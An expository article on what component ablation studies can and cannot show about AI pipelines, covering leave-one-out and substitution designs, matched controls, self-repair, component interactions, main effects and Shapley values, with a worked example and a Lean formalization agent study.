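# What component ablations can and cannot show about complex AI pipelines

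## What an ablation study is and the argument it supports

In an ablation study, researchers remove one part of an AI system, run the system again and measure what changes. Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 test questions correctly, but only 52 without its search tool. The researchers then report that the search tool contributed 18 points. Papers that introduce a new AI method often include a table of such results, because a new method usually combines several ideas and the overall score does not show which of them improved performance.

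Reviewers expect to see an ablation table. For *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) collected about 89,100 reviews of some 22,800 papers submitted between 2023 and 2025 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Nearly half the papers had at least one review that mentioned ablations. They also checked 50 papers whose reviewers had suggested a missing ablation, and in 41 cases the suggestion had been accepted and the experiment added.

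Developers may also use ablations outside research papers to decide whether to keep or delete a component, and some components are there to catch harmful behaviour. They may also cite an ablation in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Pipelines, components and configurations

A pipeline is an AI system made of several parts, such as a model, the tools it calls, a memory, and the filters and monitors around it. The successive stages of a training recipe also form a pipeline. A component is any part of a pipeline that someone can switch off, replace or leave out. Experimenters have some choice in where to divide one component from the next. For example, they can treat a search tool as one component or as three, namely an index, a ranking step and a prompt.

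In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) built an agent around a language model using five components: an instruction to plan, an interface for calling tools, a working memory, an instruction to reason step by step, and a prompt that asks the model to evaluate its own work after each step. Liu calls any subset of active components a configuration. Each component is either on or off, so there are 2⁵ = 32 configurations, from the bare model to the full agent.

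An ablation study gives each configuration a score. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses v(S) for an agent's success rate when only the modules in the set S are active. The notation comes from cooperative game theory, where v(S) is the payoff a group S of players can obtain together. If N is the set of all components, v(N) is the score of the full pipeline and v(∅) is the score with every component off. The score also depends on factors the notation omits, including the test questions, the scoring rule, the underlying model, the developers' settings and chance variation between runs.

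Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about its products. A language model writes the answers and is always on. Three other components can each be turned on or off: a retriever (R), which finds passages in the product manuals; a memory (M), which keeps notes on the conversation so far; and a proofreader (P), a second call to the model that corrects the draft answer. The company tests all eight configurations on the same 100 questions.

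| Components switched on | v(S): questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| none | 40 |
| R | 62 |
| M | 43 |
| P | 50 |
| R and M | 66 |
| R and P | 68 |
| M and P | 52 |
| R, M and P | 70 |

### Leave-one-out, add-one-in and substitution

A leave-one-out ablation removes one component from the full system and measures the change. For a component C the result is

d = v(N) − v(N without C).

In the example, removing the retriever lowers the score from 70 to 52, a drop of 18. Removing the proofreader lowers it by 4, to 66, and removing the memory lowers it by 2, to 68. When people say "the ablation" without further detail, they usually mean this measurement of how much the score drops when one component is removed.

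An add-one-in comparison instead adds one component C to a bare or smaller system S and calculates the change in score, v(S with C) − v(S). Added alone to the bare model, the retriever raises the score by 62 − 40 = 22 points, the proofreader by 10 and the memory by 3. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes a cumulative version, in which researchers start from the baseline and add the components one after another. If the company adds the retriever, then the proofreader, then the memory, the gains are 22, 6 and 2 points. They sum to 30, the full difference between 40 and 70, and would do so in any order because the intermediate scores cancel. The leave-one-out figures need not sum to the full difference, and in this example they sum to 24.

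The proofreader adds 10 points to the bare model, 6 to the model with the retriever and 4 in the full pipeline. All three figures are correct, and they differ because of an interaction, meaning that one component's effect depends on whether another is present.

Researchers can also replace a component instead of removing it. Suppose the company swaps its retriever for plain keyword search and the pipeline then scores 65. The swap lowers the score by 5 points, whereas removal lowered it by 18, so 13 of the 18 points came from having any search and only 5 from this retriever. Krishnamachari considers such a substitution the most rigorous design when the component has a natural simpler counterpart. Yang and colleagues also use substitution, although their notation suggests removal. Their agent has four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. In the baseline, a small open model,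 Llama3-8B-Instruct, runs all four. The experiment then replaces these modules with versions run by the model under test, in all 16 combinations. Their v(∅) is therefore the score of an agent with four weak modules, and a module's measured value is its advantage over the weak version.

Papers often call such changes ablations. Among 230 ablations that Abramovich and Chechik took from published papers, 59% modified a component and 41% removed one. A reader who sees "ablation" in a table heading therefore cannot assume that a component was removed.

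Leave-one-out is popular largely because it is cheap. With n components, it takes n + 1 configurations, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a pipeline for solving abstract grid puzzles in which one full run costs about $2,400 in model fees. At that rate, removing five components one at a time would cost $12,000 on top of the original run, and testing all 32 combinations would cost $76,800. The researchers ran no new ablations and instead analysed the records of their single evaluation run. They point out that this analysis cannot capture interactions between components. Cost may also partly explain why, as Liu notes, researchers in earlier work on agents removed components one at a time at best.

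### Where the method came from

The word "ablation" comes from the Latin for removal, and in medicine it means the removal of tissue. Neuroscientists learned much from such surgery about which brain regions serve which functions. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied the term to computer systems in a tutorial on speech understanding at a 1974 symposium. The symposium papers appeared as *Speech Recognition* (1975), edited by D. Raj Reddy.

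Hearsay-I, a speech recognition system that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, which exchanged hypotheses through a shared database. Engineers had designed every module, but nobody could say how much each one contributed. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) summarises Newell's argument that removing a module and watching performance was a pragmatic way to find out. The method requires graceful degradation, meaning that the system must keep working, if less well, when a part is missing. If the system crashes, the experimenter learns little more than that the part was connected to the rest.

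Researchers have long had alternatives to removing one component at a time. In *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, Paxton (1976) took four design choices in a speech system, each with two options, and tested every combination on 60 simulated utterances. One choice was whether to work outward from confidently identified words or straight through the utterance. The analysis covered both the separate effects of the choices and their interactions.

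In their 1988 general advice on evaluating AI research, Paul Cohen and Adele Howe listed ablation and substitution studies among the standard kinds of experiment. They noted that many AI systems of the time were so brittle that they collapsed when a component was removed. For those systems they recommended substitution, which means replacing a component that the researcher hopes to show is smart with a dumb one. They also wanted an ablation to provide more than a single number in a table. Anyone can predict that a program will perform worse without its cache (its store of earlier results), they observed, so it is more informative to ask whether performance drops equally on all types of problem and, if not, why.

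Usage has loosened since. Hütten and colleagues find that deep learning papers apply the word to hyperparameter tuning, structural changes and altered inputs alike, and that the experiments often serve to justify a design choice after the fact. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of trained networks, uses the word more narrowly. The component is a piece of one network, and researchers disable it by setting its values to zero or to their average, according to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). They then reason much as they would about a larger system, inferring the part's importance from the drop in performance.

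### The usual argument and its five premises

The usual form of that inference is that the score fell by d when we removed C, so C contributes d and the system needs C. Those are two conclusions from one subtraction. The reverse inference matters when someone wants to simplify a system. In that case, the argument is that the score did not fall when we removed C, so C contributes nothing and can go.

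*Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) contains a typical ablation table. The full model, which labels land use in images, scored 0.5582 on a measure of overlap between the predicted and true regions. Removing each of four components in turn lowered the score by 0.0133, 0.0073, 0.0060 and 0.0018, and the paper concludes that each component improves performance. The researchers then qualify this conclusion more than is typical. The four drops sum to 0.0284, but the full model beats the bare backbone network by 0.0925, so they suspect that the components' effects overlap. They also ran each configuration only once and warn that changes below roughly 0.005 are hard to tell from noise, a range that includes the smallest of the four drops.

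Those reservations touch two of the assumptions behind the argument. Written out in full, it needs five.

1. *The removal took away C and nothing else.* When the company deletes its proofreader, the assistant also makes one model call fewer per question. If a second call of any kind would have improved the answers, the 4 points are not a measure of proofreading.

2. *C's effect does not depend on which other parts are present.* Without this premise, d describes C in the company of particular neighbours, and another pipeline with the same component may get a different figure.

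3. *The developers tuned both versions equally well.* They may have chosen the prompts and the number of retrieved passages while the proofreader was in place. The version without it then runs on settings meant for a different system, and some of the drop may come from the poor fit.

4. *The difference is larger than chance would produce, and nobody picked it from many.* Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a gap of 4 in 100 might shrink or vanish on a repeat. A researcher who tries twenty removals and reports the most striking one has a further problem.

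5. *The score and the test setting stand for the setting in which someone will use the claim.* The company's 100 questions may be easier than what customers ask, or the count of correct answers may miss the rare harmful answer that the proofreader was there to stop.

The difference d measures C's effect only if the removal was clean and d exceeds chance. The other three premises let that result generalize. If C's effect doesn't depend on the other parts, the result applies to other configurations. If the system without C was tuned as carefully as the full system, the result applies to the best system the developers could build without C, not just to one untuned alternative. If the test is representative, the result applies to actual use. An ablation that meets none of these three conditions can still be a good experiment if its conclusion is narrow enough.

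### What a sound ablation establishes

Suppose the company removes the retriever cleanly, repeats the test many times, and the drop stays close to 18 points. It then knows that removing the retriever lowers the score by about 18 points in this configuration, at these settings and on this measure. This causal claim is stronger than any the company could make by comparing its assistant with a rival's that has no retriever, because the two products would differ in many other ways. Krishnamachari counts a clean ablation among the strongest signals of credibility an evaluation can offer, because it can reveal that a paper's novel component adds little over a well-tuned baseline. Krishnamachari also cautions that the result does not show that the component would help on another benchmark, that the components are independent of one another, or that no other component could be removed without harm.

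An ablation also does not explain the effect. *Unboxing the Black Box* distinguishes the causal importance of a component, which ablation can reveal, from the causal relationships between components, which ablation is not designed to trace. The retriever may help because its passages contain the answers, or because a page of manual in the prompt makes the model write more cautiously. Removing the retriever would cause a drop in either case, so the company would need another experiment, such as feeding in irrelevant passages, to choose between the two explanations.

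The claim that the system needs C has even less support. The assistant scored 65 with keyword search in place of the retriever, so it mostly needs some way to search the manuals. Even a component with a real effect may not be worth keeping, since 4 extra correct answers in 100 may not justify a second model call on every question. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) separates the two questions in medical imaging: an ablation can assess whether a module affects a trained system, but deciding whether to keep the module requires further evidence, including a limit on acceptable performance loss that the researchers set in advance.

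That margin matters most for the opposite argument, where a component seems to do nothing. Failing to find a drop does not show that there is none. If the company will accept a loss of up to 2 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the change after removal runs from −1 to +3, it has good evidence that any loss on this test is acceptable. An interval from −5 to +5 also includes zero, but it is compatible with a 5-point loss, more than twice what the company would accept.

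## What it means to remove a component

The usual argument from an ablation starts from the premise that the experimenters removed only component C. Whether that is true depends on what they did, and a table row labelled "without retriever" can refer to any of four operations.

### Deleting, disabling, replacing and rebuilding

Engineers at the company in the earlier example could delete the retriever's search code and the lines of the prompt that tell the model to answer from the passages below. They could instead disable the retriever and leave the prompt unchanged, so the search returns nothing and the model is still told to use passages that are not there. They could replace the retriever with a neutral stand-in, such as passages of the usual length picked at random from the manuals. Or they could rebuild the assistant without a retriever, for instance by writing a new prompt and training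 the model on the manuals.

Suppose the earlier drop from 70 to 52 came from disabling the retriever, and an assistant rebuilt without one scores 61. The 18-point drop measures how much the finished assistant relies on its retriever. An engineer planning for outages needs this figure, because it is what the company would lose if the search server failed. The rebuilt assistant scores 9 points below the original, which measures what the retriever added compared with the best assistant the company managed to build without one. A manager deciding whether to keep paying for search needs this smaller figure, and would overestimate the value of search by a factor of two by using the 18-point drop instead.

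The two figures can differ even more than that. A heating controller might average two thermometers in the same room, both reading 20 degrees. If one is unplugged and reports 0, the average falls to 10. The finished controller relied heavily on that thermometer, but a controller rebuilt to read only the other one would still get 20. The size of the error also depends on what the unplugged thermometer reports. If it sent its long-run average of 18 instead of 0, the controller would compute 19.

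*Shannon observables* (2025) contains a general result of this kind for systems that predict an outcome Y from several sources of information X. Write I(X; Y) for the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and X₋ⱼ for all the sources except j. Replacing source j with any stand-in that carries no information about the outcome or the other sources destroys

I(X; Y) − I(X₋ⱼ; Y)

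bits, whichever stand-in the experimenter picks. If the predictor made the best possible use of its sources beforehand, its loss rises by at least this amount. A predictor refitted optimally to the altered inputs loses exactly this amount. (The loss here is logarithmic, a penalty that grows as the predictor gives less probability to what actually happened.) For the two thermometers the information lost is zero bits, so all the damage came from a rule that no longer suited its inputs. Real retraining rarely reaches the optimum, so a rebuilt system usually loses somewhat more than the theoretical minimum.

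### When removal breaks an interface

Newell's requirement of graceful degradation rules out removals that crash the whole system, but partial breakage is easier to miss. Suppose the proofreader sends its corrected answer to the company's website as a record with labelled fields. Without the proofreader, the website receives a plain draft and shows an error whenever the draft contains a table. If 6 otherwise correct answers contain tables, the system scores 60 instead of 66. The company then reports an effect of 10 points when the correct figure is 4, because the broken connection caused the other 6. The engineers could find the problem by reading the failed answers, since six of them are error messages. They could then write a small adapter that puts each draft into the expected format, and run the test again.

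### Matched controls

Even when every interface still works, removing a component can take away more than its function. Removing the proofreader also removes a model call, and deleting the memory shortens the prompt as well as hiding the earlier conversation from the model. A matched control is a comparison version that holds one of these factors equal, such as prompt length, so that this factor cannot explain the difference in scores.

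An agent's memory needs several such controls because it does several things at once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a memory design with a recorder, which keeps an unaltered record of events, and a distiller, which reads that record and writes a separate store for later retrieval. A benefit could come from having the record at all, from the distilling, or from the extra computation. The company might separate these possibilities with 100 conversations in which the customer's last question depends on something said earlier. The scores below are invented.

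| Version of the assistant | What it shares with the full version | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | neither notes nor the extra call | 50 |
| Notes from another customer's conversation | prompt length | 49 |
| No notes, but a second attempt at the answer | number of model calls | 53 |
| Unedited recent conversation, cut to the length of the notes | prompt length and access to the conversation | 60 |
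| Memory as built | – | 63 |

In the plain ablation, removing the memory lowers the score by 13 points. The controls suggest that a longer prompt does nothing by itself, that an extra call adds about 3 points however the assistant uses it, and that the note-taking beats an equal length of raw conversation by only 3. Even that last comparison favours the notes, because writing them takes a call that the raw-conversation version does not get. The company could give that version a second attempt too, or supply the whole conversation, which would hold the information equal but lengthen the prompt. No single control matches everything, so the choice depends on the claim being tested. The claim that the assistant needs access to the earlier conversation is well supported here, but the evidence that the note-taking method itself works is a difference of 3 points at most.

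### An ablation of two hybrid language models

Random controls changed the meaning of the results in a recent study of language models. Most such models rely on attention, a mechanism that compares each word with the words before it and requires a lot of computation on long texts. Hybrid models combine attention with mechanisms that require less computation and carry forward a running summary. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) asked whether two small hybrids use both kinds of mechanism. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, 18 of the 24 layers use the lighter mechanism, called linear attention, and the other 6 use full attention. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, each of the 36 blocks runs both kinds side by side.

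The researchers disabled all the components of one kind and tested the models on five benchmarks. As a control, they removed the same number of layers at random. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts the next word well.

| Removed from Qwen3.5-0.8B | Mean accuracy on five benchmarks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.476 | 7.6 |
| 18 linear-attention layers | 0.202 | 268,337 |
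| 18 random layers | 0.199 | 1,748,920 |
| 6 full-attention layers | 0.210 | 625 |
| 6 random layers | 0.206 | 41,154 |

The random controls show that the model stops working when it loses a quarter of its layers, whichever they are, so the low accuracy is not evidence that either kind of layer is especially important. A mean of 0.20 is roughly what guessing would score on four multiple-choice tests and one test of arithmetic problems, so accuracy could hardly differ between removals.

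Measured by perplexity, removing 6 random layers did 66 times as much damage on average as removing the 6 attention layers, but that average depends on one of the five random trials. That trial happened to remove the model's first layer and produced a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. The first layer uses linear attention, so it stays in place when the attention layers are removed. When the first layer was spared, removing the attention layers did somewhat more damage than removing random layers. Borobia and colleagues flag the high variance and urge caution. Four trials are too few to establish which removal is worse, but they are enough to cast doubt on the factor of 66 as evidence that attention is unusually dispensable.

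The removals also differed between the two models. Skipping a layer in Qwen also removes the feed-forward network inside it, a separate processing step, whereas the Falcon experiment disabled one mechanism and left the rest of the block running. The researchers therefore avoid comparing the size of the performance drops between models. Within Falcon, removing the summary mechanism raised perplexity from 5.6 to 295, while removing attention raised it only to 17.7.

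Borobia and colleagues also did not retrain anything, and they state that disabling a part after training is not equivalent to training a model without it. Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of their controls, is a working language model from the same family that has no linear-attention layers. A language model can therefore work without linear attention, even though Qwen3.5 produces gibberish when its linear-attention layers are disabled. Designers who want to know how much of each mechanism to include have to train the alternatives. In a 2025 study that Borobia and colleagues cite, Wang and colleagues trained 72 models with different mixtures and found that three to six linear layers for every full-attention layer were enough to match an ordinary attention model at recalling information from the text.

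### Stand-ins inside a network

Researchers who ablate smaller pieces of a network always have to choose a replacement output, because the later layers need some number as input. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) lists the main options. Zero ablation and mean ablation use the zero and the average mentioned earlier. Resample ablation uses the component's output on some other input, and the researchers average the results over many such swaps. Noise ablation uses the component's output when random noise corrupts its input.

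Suppose a unit outputs 2 on half of all prompts and 10 on the other half. Zero ablation feeds the next layer a 0 and mean ablation feeds it a 6, but neither value occurs in normal operation. The later layers may then fail because the input is abnormal, which is a smaller version of the broken interface problem. Resample ablation supplies a 2 or a 10, both of which occur in normal operation. McGrath and colleagues consider it probably the most principled choice for that reason, although it is noisy and requires many samples.

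*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero, mean and resample ablation as points on one scale. The experiments use prompts that call for a verdict of true or false, each paired with a prompt that calls for the opposite verdict. At a dose of +1 the component carries its normal signal, at 0 the signal that separates true from false is gone, and at −1 it is reversed. The dose each method delivers depends on the data, not on what the experimenter intended. A single deletion tests only one dose, so it cannot show whether another component switches on when the signal disappears or responds in proportion to how far the signal has moved.

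### Self-repair

Other components often respond when one is removed. McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as the sport a named athlete plays. Every layer in such a model adds its output to a shared running total, and the model predicts the next word from that total. The researchers could therefore measure a layer's direct effect, which is how strongly its own output favours the predicted word. They could also replace the layer's output, let all the later layers run, and measure the total effect on the prediction.

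For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of input they use. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused layer 20 to increase its own contribution to the same word. Some late layers that normally suppress the leading word also suppressed it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of what the ablation had taken away, so a layer that directly contributes 10 units would show an ablation effect of about 3.

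The value of 3 correctly measures how much the finished network depends on the layer, but it badly understates what the layer does while the network is intact. Ranking parts by ablation may therefore place an important part near the bottom. Google DeepMind did not train this network to survive such damage, and did not use dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing self-repair.

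Newer work suggests that some of the apparent compensation after a layer is removed comes from the model's ordinary operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to cancel part of the previous layer's output. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction, partly replacing it. They caution that such extreme changes never occur in normal use and that the replacement may come from a separate mechanism. Still, if the next layer usually cancels a fifth of a layer's output, removing that layer also removes the cancellation, so the net drop is smaller than the layer's own contribution.

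Pipelines can compensate for a missing component in a similar way, without any hidden mechanism. A coding agent that loses its search tool may open files one at a time until it finds the right one. The ablation then shows little change in accuracy, but the agent takes longer to run.

### Text that survives its own deletion

Language models create a further difficulty, because deleting information from the prompt does not delete it from the model. LaHue, Burr and colleagues (2026), in *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?*, took 61 theorems from 12 research papers, hid each one, and divided its surrounding setup into six components, such as definitions, the mathematical objects involved, and the conditions placed on them. A model then had to guess the hidden theorem from 13 versions of the setup: one with all six components, six with one component missing,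 and six with only one component. A second model scored how well each guess matched the theorem, from 0 to 1.

The average match was 0.607 with all components present, and removing any one of them changed it little. The largest drop, 0.087, came from removing the conditions, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for six comparisons. Each component on its own did much worse than the full set. The best, the mathematical objects, scored 0.457.

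The small losses could mean that the components overlap, which is how LaHue and colleagues mainly read them. Deleted content can survive elsewhere in the prompt. Their audit found no theorem stated outright, but it flagged 58 of the 61 setups for details from which a reader might infer something about the theorem. The original papers may also have been in the model's training data. To test this, the researchers compared four papers posted after the model's estimated training cutoff with eight older ones. The average loss from leaving out one component was 0.083 on the newer papers and about zero on the older ones. This would be expected if the model were filling gaps from memory, but with so few papers the difference was not statistically significant, and the cutoff date is a third party's estimate.

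Removal also changed the length and coherence of the prompts, and the researchers do not claim to have isolated the causal importance of any component. Their comparison of old and new material is still worth copying. If the company's model was trained on the manuals, disabling the retriever on questions about old products will make search look nearly useless. Questions about a product launched last month would be a fairer test.

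### Necessary for a game, but not a part for that game

Even a clean removal can lead researchers to describe the part wrongly. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used an exact simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked which of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall the console could still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors each stopped exactly one game when removed.

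Engineers know that these transistors form simple circuits, for example for adding binary numbers. If removing one stops only Donkey Kong, that game needs a circuit that the other two can do without, and a fourth game might need it as well. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that it is a Donkey Kong transistor. Similarly, the 1,565 transistors whose removal had no visible effect may be essential to software that nobody ran.

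This experiment had none of the problems described above, because the simulation was exact, each removal took out one known part, and nothing in the chip could adapt. Even so, it showed only that these games do not start on this chip without this part. *Unboxing the Black Box* makes a similar point about neural networks, that a change in the output after an intervention is not enough to show that the component has a meaningful role of its own. The company's assistant, for example, may fail on warranty questions whenever the retriever is off simply because those answers appear only in the manuals. The failure would not show that the retriever is specialized for warranty questions.

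Jonas and Kording suggest that removing parts would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation instead of running a whole game. The equivalent for the company would be to write test questions that each depend on one ability, such as finding a passage or recalling an earlier message, and record which ones fail when a part is removed.

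## When a component's contribution depends on the others

The usual argument's second premise, that a component's effect does not depend on which other parts are present, already fails for the company's proofreader, which adds less once the retriever is on. The interaction between two components A and B measures the size of the violation:

I = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none).

For the retriever and the proofreader, I = 68 − 62 − 50 + 40 = −4. Together they gain 28 points, 4 fewer than the sum of their separate gains of 22 and 10. In a system with two components, the drop from removing one equals the gain from adding it alone plus I. The leave-one-out and add-one-in figures therefore agree only when I is zero.

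### Redundancy, synergy and interference

A positive interaction is called synergy. A negative interaction is called interference if adding one component lowers the score that the other achieves alone, and redundancy otherwise.

Leave-one-out ablation understates the contributions of redundant components. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes an extreme case in which three agents all give the same perfect answer, so any team of one or more scores 14 and an empty team scores 0. Removing any single agent leaves the score unchanged, so leave-one-out assigns each a contribution of zero. A developer who removed all three on that basis would reduce the score to 0. Partial overlap is more common. *ModelLens* (2026), which describes a system for choosing a suitable AI model for a task, reports that a model's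 name and its written description each help considerably alone but add much less together, an overlap that the leave-one-out drops did not show.

When components are synergistic, their leave-one-out figures add up to more than their joint gain. Suppose one component writes search queries and another runs them, and the system scores 40 with neither or only one of them, but 60 with both. Removing either one lowers the score by 20 points, so the two leave-one-out figures add up to 40, though the joint gain is only 20. Adding either one alone to the bare model doesn't raise the score, so a developer who adds and tests one component at a time would reject both. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) gives such cases as a reason to test combinations.

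Interference between components can make a useful one look worthless or harmful. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studied agents whose supporting software had gone through rounds of automatic revision. On a set of banking tasks, one original agent succeeded in 27.4% of attempts. A new tool interface alone raised this to 34.4%, and new task instructions alone raised it to 32.0%, but the two together raised it to only 32.6%. Removing the interface from the finished agent, which has both changes, lowers success by 0.6 points, and removing the instructions raises it by 1.8. Each change therefore looks dispensable, but removing both would lower success by 5.2 points. The best of the four versions has the new interface without the new instructions. The estimated interaction was −6.3 points, with a 95% interval from −11.7 to −1.2.

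### A factorial study of a Lean agent

With more than two components, each interaction can itself depend on what else is switched on. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, tested all eight combinations of three components. Their agent translates the statements of theorems from English into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. It does not have to prove them. The test set has 400 graduate-level theorems, 100 each from real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra. A general language model, GPT-5.2, runs the agent for up to 24 steps and can have access to three kinds of tool:

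- T, a drafting model: Herald, a smaller model trained to translate mathematics into Lean.
- F, compiler feedback: the Lean compiler, which reports errors in the current version.
- S, search: tools that look up names and definitions in Lean's mathematical library, and a web search.

The researchers kept the agent's other instructions fixed and changed only the list of available tools. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges both accepted its meaning. A Lean expert who reviewed 138 accepted translations disagreed with the verdict on 3.

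| Components switched on | Faithful translations (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 19.75 |
| T | 24.5 |
| S | 33 |
| T and S | 36 |
| F | 61.25 |
| T and F | 58.75 |
| F and S | 62 |
| T, F and S | 60.5 |

A leave-one-out ablation uses only the last row and the three rows with two components. It credits compiler feedback with 60.5 − 36 = 24.5 points, search with 60.5 − 58.75 = 1.75, and the drafting model with 60.5 − 62 = −1.5. These add up to 24.75, which is 16 points less than the 40.75 points the three components together added to the score. An add-one-in comparison starts from the first row and credits the same components with 41.5, 13.25 and 4.75 points. These add up to 59.5, which is 18.75 points more than the actual gain.

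Most of the discrepancy comes from the overlap between feedback and search. Their interaction is 62 − 61.25 − 33 + 19.75 = −12.5 with the drafting model off and 60.5 − 58.75 − 36 + 24.5 = −9.75 with it on. Zhang and colleagues report the average, −11.1.

They suggest, plausibly, that the compiler's error message about an unknown name supplies much of what a look-up would have, because the search tools query the same installation of Lean that the compiler uses. Search also helped less with the compiler in all four fields of mathematics. It raised the share of faithful translations by between 5 and 14 percentage points without the compiler, depending on the field, while the change with the compiler ranged from a loss of half a point to a gain of 4 points.

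This overlap also appears in the odds, so it is not caused by measuring in percentage points. Search alone doubles the odds of a faithful translation, from about one success for every four failures to about one for every two, but it raises them by only 3% when the compiler is already there.

The drafting model and the compiler interfere with each other. The drafts raise the baseline score by 4.75 points but lower the score by 2.5 when the compiler is on and search is off. The interaction averages −5.9 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a specialist's draft may keep the agent on a poor formulation it would otherwise have abandoned. The evidence for actual harm is weak, since 2.5 points is 10 theorems out of 400. Drafting and search hardly interact, at −0.4 points on average.

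### Main effects

One way to summarise such a table is by each component's main effect, which is its average effect over all settings of the others. Compiler feedback adds 41.5 points to the baseline, 34.25 when only the drafting model is on, 29 when only search is on, and 24.5 when both are on, so its main effect is 32.3 points. Search has a main effect of 6.8, the average of 13.25, 11.5, 0.75 and 1.75. The drafting model has a main effect of 0.9, the average of 4.75, 3, −2.5 and −1.5.

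The 95% intervals run from 28.7 to 35.9 for feedback, from 3.6 to 10.0 for search, and from −2.1 to 4.0 for drafting. Each estimate uses all 400 theorems under all eight configurations, which makes a main effect more precise than a comparison of two rows. But search adds about 12 points without the compiler and about 1 point with it, so its average effect of 6.8 points is not close to its effect in any configuration.

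### The Shapley value

Shapley values always add up to the total gain, but main effects need not, and here they fall slightly short, at 40.06. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, and it has become a central concept in cooperative game theory, according to *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008). *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

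A component's Shapley value is the amount it raises the pipeline's score when it is switched on, averaged over every order in which the components can be switched on one at a time. Three components have six possible orders.

| Order | Gain from F | Gain from S | Gain from T |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, S, T | 41.5 | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| F, T, S | 41.5 | 1.75 | −2.5 |
| S, F, T | 29 | 13.25 | −1.5 |
| S, T, F | 24.5 | 13.25 | 3 |
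| T, F, S | 34.25 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| T, S, F | 24.5 | 11.5 | 4.75 |
| **Average** | **32.54** | **7.04** | **1.17** |

Every row adds up to 40.75, so the averages do too. For n components the general formula is

φ(C) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with C) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other components, |S| is the number of components in that set, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those components come before C. With three components, the weights are 1/3 for joining the empty set, 1/6 for joining each of the two single components, and 1/3 for coming last. A main effect gives each of these four cases a weight of 1/4, which is why the two measures come out so close here.

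*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists four conditions and notes that only this formula, the Shapley value, meets all four. The shares must add up to the total. Two components that always make the same difference must get equal shares. A component that never makes any difference must get nothing. If the score is the sum of two other scores, each component's share must be the sum of its shares of those two.

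The four calculations answer different questions.

| Calculation | F | S | T | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24.5 | 1.75 | −1.5 | 24.75 | What would the full agent lose without this part? |
| Add-one-in | 41.5 | 13.25 | 4.75 | 59.5 | What does this part give alone? |
| Main effect | 32.31 | 6.81 | 0.94 | 40.06 | How much does it help on average, over all settings of the others? |
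| Shapley value | 32.54 | 7.04 | 1.17 | 40.75 | How should the parts share credit for the total gain? |

Add-one-in, leave-one-out and the Shapley value differ only in how they treat interactions. Compiler feedback alone adds 41.5 points. Its overlap with search reduces that gain by 12.5 points, and its interference with drafting reduces it by 7.25. The overlap with search is 2.75 points smaller when the drafting model is on, so those points are added back. Add-one-in ignores these adjustments. Leave-one-out applies them in full to every component involved, so it subtracts the same 12.5 points from both feedback and search. The Shapley value splits each adjustment equally among the components involved, which gives feedback 41.5 − 6.25 − 3.63 + 0.92 = 32.54.

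### The objection that nobody would build these systems

Some of the orders in the Shapley calculation are unrealistic. A team with Lean installed would give its agent the compiler before anything else. Yet of the 7.0 points credited to search, 6.3 come from the three orders in which search is added before the compiler. Critics first raised this objection about explanations of single predictions, where the "players" are a model's inputs. Kumar and colleagues point out that the calculation can require running the model on combinations of inputs that could never occur. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that some sets of inputs should not count when explaining a model, even if game theory allows every coalition.

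One reply is Frye and colleagues' proposal to average only over sensible orders. If the compiler must come first, only the top two rows of the table of orders remain. Feedback then gets 41.5 points, search 1.25 and drafting −2.0, which still adds up to 40.75. But the shares now depend heavily on someone's opinion of what counts as a sensible order, which Kumar and colleagues regard as a significant limitation.

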